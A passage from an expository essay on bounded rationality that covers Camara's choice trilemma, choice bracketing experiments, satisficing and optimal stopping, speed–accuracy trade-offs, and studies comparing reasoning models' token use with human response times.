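Camara's greedy algorithm avoids this. It goes through the accounts in order and picks the asset that adds most to the payoff, given what it has already picked and assuming that all later accounts will pay nothing. In the first account, it takes the asset that pays on 99 and 100. In the second, the same asset would only raise the payment on those two numbers from €1 to €2, which adds about 0.008, while the account's own number adds 0.01. The algorithm therefore takes the account's own number here and in every later account, which gives the best portfolio.

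The greedy rule won't always do this well, but it guarantees at least half of the best payoff whenever more is never worse and the agent has diminishing returns. Camara adapted it from a method that David Johnson published in 1974 for meeting as many conditions as possible. For a large class of goals, including the square root of total income, no rule that is both coherent and tractable can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff as the number of decisions grows. Camara's choice trilemma is that an agent with such a goal can have any two of coherence, tractability and a guaranteed share of the best payoff, but not all three. The proof relies on the crib-sheet conjecture. It also cites the theorem about Hadwiger separability at one step, but the surviving weaker version is enough there.

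The greedy rule is incoherent because of the order in which it treats the accounts. Its choices fit a ranking in which any chance of a gain in the first account, however small, outweighs a guaranteed gain in the second. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions exclude such a ranking, since they require that when one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

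Camara also has an argument that doesn't depend on guarantees. Whatever fast and coherent rule an agent uses, it could also run the greedy algorithm on each menu and keep whichever bundle serves its goal better. This combined rule would never do worse than the original and would sometimes do better. But it might choose one bundle over another from one menu and reverse that choice in a different menu, so no single utility function would explain the agent's behaviour, and an observer who judged rationality by coherence would prefer the original rule despite its worse results.

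An agent's gain from giving up coherence depends on the menus it faces. Separate decisions do badly in the wheel example because one wheel determines the outcome of every account. If each account had its own wheel, taking the asset with the 2% chance in every account would be the best choice for anyone who prefers more money to less.

### Do people decide separately?

Many people decide things separately, even when doing so loses them money. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports that 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Their combined choice gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned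 down would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined gambles, everyone chose the better pair. These choices were hypothetical, but when Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real money, 28% chose the inferior pair and 11% chose the better one.

Theorem 1 doesn't predict the mistake in this experiment, which Camara cites as evidence of choice bracketing. An agent that maximises the expected utility of its total money never picks a pair that is $10 worse whatever happens. If it is also tractable in Camara's sense, it is risk neutral, so it takes the 25% chance of $1,000, worth $250 on average, and is indifferent between the two losses. A coherent agent could choose the popular pair only if it had a separate utility for each source of money and was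 cautious about gains but not about losses, and then the choice would not be a mistake by its own standards. There are also only four combinations, so comparing them takes little computation.

Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk*, explains the mistake by giving up expected utility. In one version of the theory, a person replaces each gamble with the sure amount that seems equally good, then combines the amounts. Suppose she values the 25% chance of $1,000 at $200 and the 75% chance of losing $1,000 at −$700. The popular pair then seems worth $240 − $700 = −$460 and the better pair $200 − $750 = −$550. Her arithmetic is correct, and the mistake comes from replacing each gamble with a sure amount before combining them. Zhang's theory overlaps with expected utility where utility is a sum, as it is for the agents in Theorem 1.

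Bracketing is harmless for those agents. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that choices fail to reveal whether a person brackets narrowly or broadly exactly when the person's preferences are additive, because both methods then lead to the same choices. An experiment can therefore detect narrow bracketing only in people who would have chosen differently if they had considered everything together. Theorem 1 doesn't describe these people, at least if they care only about the combined outcome.

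Tversky and Kahneman's gambles can show that someone does not bracket broadly, but not that they bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman designed three experiments that test for both. About 300 people from student participant pools in Canada each made five decisions, some of them in two parts, and were paid for one chosen at random. In one decision, part one gave them 10 tokens to divide between an asset that paid $1 per token on a low roll of a die and another that paid $1.20 per token on a high roll. Part two gave them 16 tokens to divide in the same way, but both assets paid $1 per token. Someone who considers both parts together can bet all 10 tokens in part one on the high roll, where they earn more, and then bet 14 on the low roll and 2 on the high roll in part two. This pays $14 on either roll. The most common answer was to bet 6 of the 10 tokens and 8 of the 16 on the high roll, which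 pays $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. That is riskier and pays less on average ($13.60).

Ellis and Freeman assigned each person to the model that best predicted their choices, with a penalty for models that could fit almost any choices. In the experiment with the die, they classified 78% as narrow bracketers and 2% as broad. The figures were 75% and 10% when people divided money between two strangers, and 67% and 27% when they bought imaginary apples and oranges that had a known cash value. The 2023 draft's introduction gives a range of only 6–13% for broad bracketers, which doesn't match the draft's detailed results. In the version published in 2024, Ellis and Freeman put the overall shares at 74% narrow, 13% broad and 6% in between.

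In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.41 and $1.67 less than the maximum in the two decisions that had two parts, while broad bracketers earned $0.29 and $0.11 less. In a one-part decision both groups lost only 3 or 4 cents on average, so the narrow bracketers weren't simply worse at choosing.

It is less clear why people do this. Combining the two parts took only addition, and the decision with the die allowed just 187 combinations. In an online version with 200 people, telling some of them to examine both parts first had no significant effect on how many bracketed broadly, and only two people in the whole sample did. Among those who had to click to see each part, 28 had looked at both before making their final choices in both two-part decisions, and 21 of these still bracketed narrowly. Neither lack of information nor NP-hardness can explain their choices. Ellis and Freeman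 suggest that some people don't know how to combine the parts or don't realise that it pays, and that others want to keep the decision simple. A limited mind might well need to decide things separately in larger problems and carry the habit over to small ones, but the experiments don't test this.

A newer experiment casts doubt on whether most people follow a consistent rule. De Giorgi, Omar and Post (2026), in *Analyzing Individual Bracketing Behavior in Risk Aggregation Tasks*, gave people pairs of independent gambles with real money at stake. Only a minority consistently bracketed broadly or narrowly. Most took partial account of the other gamble, and how much they did so varied a lot from one choice to the next. De Giorgi and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency, not as a systematic way to save mental effort. Ellis and Freeman found few partial bracketers, but they used different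 tasks and assigned each person to a single model, so the methods may explain part of the disagreement. If De Giorgi and colleagues are right, most people lack the coherence that Camara's theorem assumes.

### Small menus and hard menus

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reached an apparently opposite conclusion in 2011. They considered a finite record of a shopper's choices, each made within a budget. As Camara explains, they proved that if any utility function accounts for the record, then so does one that is tractable to maximise. Some economists had argued that shoppers need shortcuts such as mental accounting because the consumer's problem is NP-hard in general. The 2011 result weakens this argument, because the preferences that make the problem hard need not be the ones that explain what shoppers do.

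The two results are compatible. An economist with a finite record of choices can look for a convenient utility function that fits it. Camara's agent must respond to every possible menu, including every choice between two lotteries, and these responses determine its utility function completely, apart from the scale. Risk also matters, because if every outcome is certain and more is always better, an agent with a separate menu for each decision can take the largest item from each, whatever its utility function.

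No finite record of choices could prove that an agent has intractable preferences because, as Camara points out, an algorithm can store the best answers to any finite list of menus and use a cruder rule for the rest. The theorem restricts how an agent's choices vary as menus grow without limit, and it implies nothing about any particular menu. An investor with 20 either-or choices has about a million portfolios, which a laptop can compare in moments. With 100 choices, comparing them all is infeasible, but the theorem doesn't identify the point between 20 and 100 at which she must start making each choice separately, or imply that she must do so at all if her menus happen to be easy.

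The hard menus in the proof tie many assets to the same events, in a pattern that encodes a puzzle like the host's. Camara accepts that maximising expected utility may be tractable for all the menus that matter in a given economic model and recommends that economists check whether it is. But Camara also asks why we should assume that an agent that must fail on some menus succeeds on exactly the ones we care about.

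The hardness also depends on the choices being either-or. Suppose our investor can split each account between the two assets in any proportion. If she has a list of the possible events, maximising the expected square root of her total income becomes a convex optimization problem, which standard methods solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Theorem 1 therefore gives little reason to expect risk neutrality from a fund that trades thousands of shares in small amounts. It is more relevant to a company deciding which of 100 factories to build, since the company must either build a whole factory or not build it at all.

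## When does a bounded agent stop searching or thinking?

An agent with more options than it can examine has to decide when it has seen enough. Take someone who is selling a used car. She can always wait for another buyer, but each one costs her an afternoon. Suppose the offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each costs c to obtain, and earlier buyers stay interested. If her best offer so far is r, the next one beats it with probability 1 − r, and by (1 − r)/2 on average when it does. One more look is therefore worth (1 − r)²/2, which is more than c as long as r is below

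1 − √(2c)

She should accept the first offer above this level. She only needs to think one step ahead. Her best offer can't get worse, so if another search isn't worth its cost now, it never will be.

Economists call the lowest offer the seller will accept her reservation level. If each look costs 0.02, that level is 0.8. One offer in five is that good, so she sees five buyers on average. If each look costs 0.08, the level falls to 0.6 and she sees 2.5 buyers on average. An agent that maximises expected utility, counting the cost of searching, therefore behaves as a satisficer.

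The cost of looking implies by itself only that the seller will often stop before she has seen every offer. For her acceptance level to stay constant, she must also know how offers are distributed, face the same cost for each look, and have no deadline. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, prove a general version in which the level depends on the cost and the distribution but not on the number of options. With a deadline, her level falls as fewer buyers remain. Suppose looks are free, but the seller is about to move abroad and buyers don't wait. She should take anything from the last buyer, anything above 0.5 from the one before, and anything above 0.625 from the one before that. If she doesn't know what such cars sell for, her level should also fall after a run of low offers, because they are evidence about the market.

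In Simon's account, the acceptable level is an aspiration that rises when the agent easily finds satisfactory options and falls when it has trouble finding them. The agent doesn't compute this level, and it doesn't need to know the cost of a look or the distribution of offers. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found rules of this kind among 628 used-car dealers. Most set the initial price in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut it by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days.

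An agent that adapts its level instead of computing it loses more in some environments than in others. Suppose our seller starts by demanding 0.95, lowers her demand by 0.05 after each refusal, and never goes back to an earlier buyer. When a look costs 0.02, she averages 0.76 after paying for her looks, compared with 0.80 under the best rule. When a look costs 0.08, she averages 0.44, compared with 0.60 under the best rule and 0.42 from taking the first offer.

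### Stopping rules for a small memory

Satisficing also follows from a limit on memory. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, considers a finite automaton that reads a list of options one at a time and either stops or continues after each. The current option takes up no memory, but the automaton's state must carry everything it needs from earlier ones. A satisficer needs only one state, because while it is still reading, the only information it needs about earlier options is that none was good enough. If the list runs out, it takes the last option. Salant also proves the converse, that every rule a one-state automaton can carry out is a satisficing rule.

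An automaton needs n − 1 states to always find the best of n possible options, because it must remember the best one so far. With 100 possible flights, that is 99 states instead of one. Salant also proves that with fewer than n − 1 states, the choice between at least one pair of options must depend on which comes first. This holds however well or badly the agent uses its memory. As an example of an order effect, Salant cites a 1981 internal study by American Airlines in which travel agents booked the first flight on the screen 53% of the time, though some of those flights may have been the best ones.

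If the agent makes the best use of a few states, and the list comes from a random process that doesn't change, its rule is a more elaborate kind of satisficing. With K states, it ranks K − 1 selected options fully and remembers the best of them that it has met. The better the remembered option, the higher the agent's acceptable level, because it has more to fall back on. The agent favours options near the start of the list, but it may also take a last option that it would have ignored in the middle.

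Some evidence suggests that people limit the number of memory states they use. In the experiments in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, most people facing a simple repeated choice used rules with fewer states than the best rule required. They switched to the best rule when a computer kept track of past events for them, so their difficulty was in keeping track rather than in working out what to do.

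A satisficer facing an endless series of offers might never stop, though the chance is small. A seller who waits for 0.8 has about one chance in 70,000 of still looking after 50 buyers. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026) show in *Decisions over Sequences* that if there are finitely many possible options, any rule that stops on every sequence has a maximum number of looks. If it had no maximum, some sequences would keep it looking for arbitrarily long. Infinitely many of these would share a first option, infinitely many of those would share a second, and so on, which gives a sequence on which the rule never stops, a contradiction. A finite automaton can therefore carry out any such rule, although it may need a great many states.

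### How people search a list

Caplin and colleagues tested satisficing on students at New York University. Each option was a sum of money written in words as a series of additions and subtractions, so working out its value took effort. Most of the sums were small, with an average of about $4. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had either three or seven operations. In the first experiment, 22 students chose without a time limit and missed the best option in 38% of rounds. The miss rate ranged from 7% for 10-option lists with three operations per option to 65% for 40-option lists with seven.

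Final choices don't show how someone searched, so the second experiment recorded how each person's selection changed over time, which Caplin and colleagues call the choice process. The 76 students could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so they did best by always selecting the largest sum they had found so far. If they examined the sums one by one, each switch should be to a larger sum. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten selections fitted this pattern.

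The students also tended to continue while their selected sum was below a certain level and to stop once it was above. A fixed level for each type of list accounted for about 86% of these decisions with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with the 50% expected if they stopped at random. A fixed time limit explained the decisions much less well. Students who found a large sum at once stopped early, and those who switched most often took longest. Miscalculation alone didn't explain the students' choices either. A model in which they checked every option but made errors predicted that they would miss the best one in 44% of the hardest lists, but they missed it in 81%.

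The levels themselves fit the theory less well. In lists of ten, the estimated level was $9.54 for simple sums and $6.36 for complicated ones, as expected if complicated sums take more effort. But in lists of forty the levels rose to $15.54 and $10.84, although the optimal level doesn't depend on the length of the list. The first experiment had the same pattern for simple sums, with levels of about $10 in the short list and $16 in the long one. Given the distribution of prizes, those two levels would both be optimal only if checking a sum cost about 32 cents' worth of effort in the short list and 7 cents' worth in the long one, but the sums were equally hard in both.

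The students should also have lowered their levels as the two minutes went by, because the computer might already have fixed the payment, which made searching less and less valuable. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. The evidence is therefore good that people satisfice, but poor that they compute the best level. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes during choices under time pressure and found that the stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

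The order of the options also mattered, as it must for an agent with few memory states. Caplin and colleagues classified 53% of the students in the second experiment as searching from the top of the screen to the bottom. These students did worse when the best sum was near the bottom.

### When is there enough evidence?

An agent with only two options may still have to decide how much evidence to collect. Suppose a bag contains either 70% red balls and 30% blue ones or the reverse, with equal probability. You draw a ball, put it back, and repeat until you are ready to say which colour is more common in the bag. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a sequential test for such problems. You keep drawing until one colour is ahead by a fixed number, then choose that colour.

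If you stop at a lead of one, you make a single draw and are right 70% of the time. On average, a lead of two takes 3.4 draws and raises accuracy to 84%, a lead of three takes 6.4 draws and raises it to 93%, and a lead of four takes 9.3 draws and raises it to 97%. If you fixed the number of draws in advance, you would need 13 to match the accuracy of a lead of three. Wald's test saves draws because it stops early when the first few balls agree. According to *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), no other policy reaches a given level of confidence faster.

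This trade-off between speed and accuracy arises for any agent whose evidence comes in small, unreliable pieces. The agent should choose how large a lead to wait for based on how harmful delays and errors are. One draw may be enough for a bet of a few cents, while a medical diagnosis may need many more.

Animals also trade speed against accuracy, as reviewed in *Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making* (Chittka, Skorupski and Raine, 2009). Bees that choose quickly between flowers of similar colours make more mistakes than bees that take their time. When experimenters penalise mistakes, all the bees become more accurate and typically slow down. The trade-off disappears when the colours are easy to tell apart, because a quick look is enough. Bees that have met camouflaged crab spiders scan flowers for nearly twice as long as it takes to detect a conspicuous spider. Mice that could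 choose how long to sniff an odour sniffed briefly and did worse than they could have, perhaps because a guess earned a reward half the time. Chittka and colleagues warn that biologists who measure only accuracy can mistake a sensible quick guess for an inability to tell two things apart.

Slower choices can also be less accurate. In an experiment described in Scientific American, honeybees averaged 0.6 seconds on correct choices and 1.2 seconds on incorrect ones. Wald's test can produce the same pattern when some choices are harder than others. Suppose half the bags are split 90–10 and half 60–40, and the agent always waits for a lead of three. Its correct answers then take an average of 5.7 draws and its wrong answers 8.1, because nearly all the errors come from the hard bags, which also take longer. Waiting for a larger lead would still make the agent slower and more accurate. To test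 for this trade-off, an experimenter therefore has to compare choices of equal difficulty, or change the penalty for errors and measure the effect on speed and accuracy.

Even an organism without neurons can show the trade-off. In *Speed–accuracy trade-offs during foraging decisions in the acellular slime mould Physarum polycephalum*, Latty and Beekman (2010) had slime moulds, which are single giant cells, choose the best of three foods. The slime moulds traded speed against accuracy when the choice was difficult, as humans do, according to the summary in *Decision-making without a brain*. In other experiments, slow explorers chose more accurately than fast ones. When slime moulds competed for food, fast explorers did better with only one source, and slow explorers did better with two of different quality.

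*Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* reports that slime moulds offered three equally good foods reached one sooner when all three were richer. People also decided faster among equal options when the options were better. If each moment of delay reduced the payoff by a fixed amount, the quality of equal options should not affect decision speed, since there is nothing to gain by telling them apart. These results make sense if delay reduces the payoff more when the options are better. But a slime mould might also grow faster towards richer food, so its speed is weaker evidence than people's.

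### The value of one more thought

Thinking is like drawing balls from a bag because each step takes time and may change the agent's mind. Around 1990 Eric Horvitz, and independently Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, used this idea to design computer programs that decide what to think about. They assigned each possible step a value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) defines as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating.

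A bounded agent should stop thinking when no line of thought it has time for is likely enough to change what it does, even if it is still very uncertain. Suppose a driver expects her usual route to the airport to take 40 minutes and another route 45. She can check the traffic on the second route and expects to learn that it will take either 30 minutes or 60, with equal probability. If it will take 30, she will switch and save 10 minutes; otherwise she will keep to her usual route. Checking therefore saves five minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less than that. If the only possible answers were 42 and 48 minutes, checking would be useless, because she would take her usual route either way.

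By this standard, thinking very little can be best. Vul and colleagues consider an agent that chooses between two actions by imagining a few ways things might turn out and taking the action that comes out ahead most often. They assume that these samples reflect the true probabilities, and that the chance of the first action being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A random guess is then right 50% of the time and an ideal agent 75%. One sample makes the agent right 67% of the time, which is two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Three samples raise this to 70% and five to 71%.

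Suppose acting takes five seconds and each sample takes one second, and the agent gains a point for every right choice and loses one for every wrong choice. With one sample per decision, it makes ten decisions a minute and scores an average of 3.3 points a minute. With three samples it makes 7.5 decisions and scores 3.0, and with five it makes six and scores 2.6. Vul and colleagues calculate that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If wrong choices lose no points and a sample takes as long as the action, the agent should choose without sampling.

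The argument depends on the agent having another decision waiting, so that it can use the time it saves. That is realistic for a bee in a meadow but not for a couple buying a house. The argument also requires that the agent can draw samples from the right probabilities, which may itself be a hard computation. The best number of samples can also be large, reaching as many as 75 when each sample takes very little time and there are 32 options instead of two.

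An agent of this kind should think more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked for this in 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay. They inferred the number of samples people took from how often they chose the better option, and found that it rose with the stakes (a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales). This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies differed in many other ways, nobody observed the samples, and the stakes and the inferred number of samples both depend partly on the same probability of reward.

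### Thinking about how long to think

Working out the value of a computation is also a computation. If the driver spends ten minutes deciding whether to make a five-minute check, she has gained nothing, and deciding whether to spend those ten minutes would also take time. Good proposed that an agent should maximise expected utility, taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes. The regress objection is that an agent that had to justify every step of thought by a previous one could never begin.

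Russell and Wefald's programs avoided most of the work by estimating the value of the next computation as if the agent would act straight after it, ignoring any further computations that might follow. This approximation gives the right answer for the car seller, but it can make an agent stop much too soon when computations are useful only in combination. For example, after Vul and colleagues' agent has taken one sample, a second will either agree with the first or produce a tie, and the agent gains nothing by switching in either case. The one-step estimate is therefore zero, so the agent stops even if samples are free. It stays at 67%, when unlimited free samples would bring it to 75%.

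A fixed rule needs no estimate. The seller can always hold out for 0.8, just as a chess player can give every move two minutes. The regress ends because the agent follows the rule without asking whether it is worth following. But the rule doesn't adapt when circumstances change. Holding out for 0.8 is the best policy when a look costs 0.02, but when a look costs 0.08 it nets only 0.5 on average, while the best policy would net 0.6.

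The third reply is that an agent can learn when to stop. Oh and Gobet review models in which people learn from experience which way of thinking suits which kind of problem. In another model, people use the feeling of knowing a name to decide whether to keep searching memory for it. Researchers have trained language models similarly, by rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely and penalising each token. Using a learned policy takes little computation because the agent has already done most of the work of finding it. But no calculation guarantees that the policy is the best one or that it will suit a new situation.

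The students in Caplin and colleagues' experiments may have brought such a policy with them from everyday life, where people often don't know what is on offer. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people search longer lists more thoroughly partly to find out. The students set higher levels for longer lists even though they had already seen a graph of how the prizes were distributed and could learn nothing more about that distribution by searching.

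## Do people and AI models spend more effort on the same problems?

How long an agent should think also depends on the problem. If some problems take more steps than others no matter who solves them, very different solvers should slow down and fail on the same problems. We can't be sure in advance that this is true of people, because there is no formal description of how the brain computes. Bossaerts and colleagues expect people with limited time and memory to solve fewer problems as the required computation grows. Several experiments have tested this on problems whose difficulty computer scientists know how to measure.

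### Puzzles for people and monkeys

The knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg. She has one item that weighs 6 kg and is worth €66, and two that weigh 5 kg and are worth €50 each. If she packs greedily, she starts with the 6 kg item because it is worth the most per kilogram, and then nothing else fits. The other two items together are worth €100. She can find this answer by trying each item in turn as the first one packed and filling the remaining space greedily. Harder puzzles require her to try every pair of items as a starting point, or every set of three. The size of the starting set she needs is a measure of difficulty called Sahni-k, which is 1 in this example.

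In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack puzzles with 10 to 12 items each, and two attempts of up to four minutes at every puzzle. People found the best set in 37% of attempts. Their success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest puzzle to 74% on the easiest, and was lower when Sahni-k was higher. Still, their sets were worth 97.4% of the best possible value on average, compared with 85.3% for a full knapsack packed at random.

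Sahni-k depends on one particular way of packing a knapsack. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) uses measures that don't depend on a solving method and apply to quite different problems. Each person answered yes-or-no questions of one kind. Some decided whether a knapsack could hold a given value, others whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length, and others whether some setting of five switches would light every lamp. The lamp puzzle has the same structure as the host's guest-list problem with five guests.

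A problem's difficulty depends partly on how tightly its conditions constrain the answer. A host with few conditions for a guest list can nearly always find an acceptable one, and a host with very many soon finds that they contradict each other. The hard cases lie in between. If there are many possible guests and each condition mentions three of them, the problem changes from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.26 conditions per possible guest. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), a standard computer solver had to make the most branching decisions near this point.

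Another measure is the gap between the target and the best possible result, as a share of the total value of the items. If someone asks whether our hiker can carry €40 worth of items, the gap is 60/166, or 0.36, and she can say yes at once because any single item will do. If the target is €99, the gap is less than 0.01, and she has to find the best set before she can answer.

People made more mistakes near the threshold in all three problems. They also spent longer there, by about 16 seconds in the lamp puzzles and 5 seconds in the route puzzles (the knapsack puzzles had a fixed time). The gap accounted for 74% of the differences in accuracy between route puzzles and 47% between knapsack puzzles, but only 17% between lamp puzzles. The lamp results are hard to interpret because every solvable lamp puzzle had a gap of zero. People also spent the longest on the lamp puzzles with the most conditions,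 probably because there was more to read.

The puzzles were too small for NP-hardness to explain the errors, since five switches have only 32 settings and six items form only 64 sets. The experiment shows that features which make a puzzle slow for a computer also make it slow for a person, even when the puzzle is small enough for a computer to solve instantly. This is informative because computer scientists developed these measures without assuming any limit on memory. When the answer was no, people searched longer if the target was only just out of reach. If they had tried settings at random, they would have searched equally long on all of these puzzles, so Franco and colleagues infer that people rule out whole groups of possibilities by reasoning.

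Monkeys show a similar pattern. In *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, Hong and Stauffer (2023) taught two macaques that 11 images stood for different amounts of juice. The monkeys saw five images at a time and could select any of them, but got nothing if the total exceeded 0.8 ml. Both earned a smaller share of the best possible reward on more complex puzzles. Across attempts at the same puzzle, when a monkey's choice matched a method that compares combinations, it waited longer before the first selection and less between later ones, as if it had already worked out the whole set. Deliberation time therefore depends on the solver's method as well as on the problem.

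### Reasoning tokens and response times

The natural measure of a reasoning model's effort is the number of tokens it writes before answering. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and models the same seven kinds of problems and compared this number with people's response times. They counted tokens instead of seconds because a model's speed depends more on its hardware than on its effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort. The ARC challenge, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took both the most.

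The correlation between the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used and people's response times averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 across the seven kinds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in step, and 0 that they are unrelated. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, and almost any step-by-step solver would need more steps for a grid puzzle than for a sum, so it is less impressive than it looks. The 0.57 is more informative because it compares problems of the same kind, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained.

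Three critical letters followed in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them. Hu and Wang (2026) summarize the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that the correlation doesn't show that the tokens help the model solve problems. When they varied the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, its accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2, so perhaps it had only learned to be wordy. De Varda and colleagues replied that the traces are linked to accuracy and grow with the features that make sums difficult. Both can be true of a model that also writes long traces for the easiest sums.

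Y. Hu argued that a reasoning trace may be scaffolding, text that helps a model produce its next words without representing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace need not be faithful for its length to reflect the effort of thinking. This seems right, since a person's response time also measures their effort without revealing their thoughts. But factors other than difficulty can lengthen a trace. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about three times as much reasoning when a choice came with a default option.

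Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, as birds and cars do. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that the match in effort between people and models still needs explaining. They attribute it to what the problems demand of a good solver, not to the method each solver uses.

Hu and Wang then tested whether the match between token counts and human times depends on the effort setting. They ran two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. The correlation across kinds was 0.89 at every setting, and the average match within kinds changed by less than 0.01. But the setting changed the length of the traces only modestly, and hardly at all in arithmetic. If the number of tokens hardly changes, its correlation with human times can't change much either, so this is a weak test. Hu and Wang conclude that the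 setting acts as a ceiling on length, and that training has already fixed how much the model writes about each problem.

Their arithmetic results are a better answer to the objection that the models are just wordy. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder type of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when the sum was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model's traces showed the same difference. A general habit of writing at length would not produce such a detailed match.

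The match also depends on how a model was trained. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment with distillation, in which student models learn to imitate a teacher's traces. The teachers had been trained with rewards for correct answers, and the length of their traces had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times. The students also wrote long traces, but their correlation was only 0.34. A model can evidently learn to write long traces without learning which problems need them.

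### When the form of a problem gives nothing away

A model might recognize a hard type of problem and write more about it without doing more work. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule this out by using problems whose form reveals little about their difficulty. Each of the 160 problems gave the start and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

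Arthur collected answers from 120 people and compared their response times with the number of tokens seven reasoning models used, after removing the effect of text length, because longer problems take longer to read whatever their difficulty. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Averaging over many runs raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so single traces contain a lot of noise.

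DeepSeek-V3, which is not trained as a reasoning model, also matched people when Arthur told it to think step by step. Its correlation of 0.20 was the lowest but still significant, and the difference between V3 and R1 could be due to chance. A model can therefore match people to some extent on problems like these without being rewarded for correct reasoning. Learning from human text may be enough to make V3 write more about stories that people find puzzling.

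People also did worse on the problems that R1 got wrong, answering 48% of them correctly, compared with 83% of the problems it solved. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models reason about the problems instead of recalling memorized answers. But when people choose between two options and are right about half the time, the problem may have two defensible answers. The shared failures would then reflect flawed questions rather than a limit common to people and models.

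Arthur also found some benefit from extra effort. On the third of problems that people found hardest, GPT-OSS-20B was right 54% of the time at low effort and 69% at high effort. High effort gave no such advantage on the easiest third. Averages over all problems, like those in Vankov and colleagues' experiment, can hide such a benefit.

### Spending more and spending well

Thinking longer about harder problems isn't always a good use of an agent's effort, because further computation can have little value when a problem is very hard. Someone with five minutes left in an exam should skip a question that would take an hour.

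Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On 400 ARC-type grid puzzles, reasoning models tended to write more about the puzzles that took people longer. But on any given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed reasoning traces were about a quarter longer than their successful ones. Some people seem to have given up early, since the quickest quarter of failures involved few changes to the grid. The models' failed traces contained more words like "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of similar length.

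The contrast was similar for intuitive reasoning but less clear for problems about relations between things, where success took longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Each model tried each problem only once, so the comparison is between different models on the same problem, not repeated attempts by one model. A long attempt can also be reasonable even if it fails, because the agent doesn't know in advance whether more thought will succeed. Wang proposes randomly varying a model's token budget on the same problem to measure how much the extra tokens improve its chances.

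People don't always stop at a sensible point either. In Murawski and Bossaerts's knapsack experiment, the average gain from further search soon fell to zero, but people kept searching long afterwards. They submitted almost every attempt before the time limit, so they were not simply using up the time.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that a model can learn to economize without a reward for doing so. They gave models records of trials in which several variables were on or off and asked which two variables determined the outcome. A model could test one pair after another or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that didn't fit. There are 3 pairs to test with three variables and 120 with 16. Models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were many.

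The shift also depended on how useful elimination was. Suppose 8 of the 16 variables are on in a trial with a positive outcome. If the rule is that both variables must be on, this trial leaves 28 of the 120 possible pairs. If exactly one must be on, it leaves 64. Models used elimination less under the second rule, and one family hardly used it. The models' traces also grew longer with more variables and more trials.

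Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges by itself when models reason at length. The evidence shows that the models adjusted in sensible directions, but not that they made the best use of their tokens. They worked on one problem at a time, so wasting tokens on one problem never left them with too few for another. Hu and colleagues also mention that a model may need to write longer traces because it has trouble keeping track of intermediate results.

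### One budget for six problems

In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The six problems in each set shared one budget, equal to 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit. The budget was a number of tokens or, when the models had tools, a number of tool actions.

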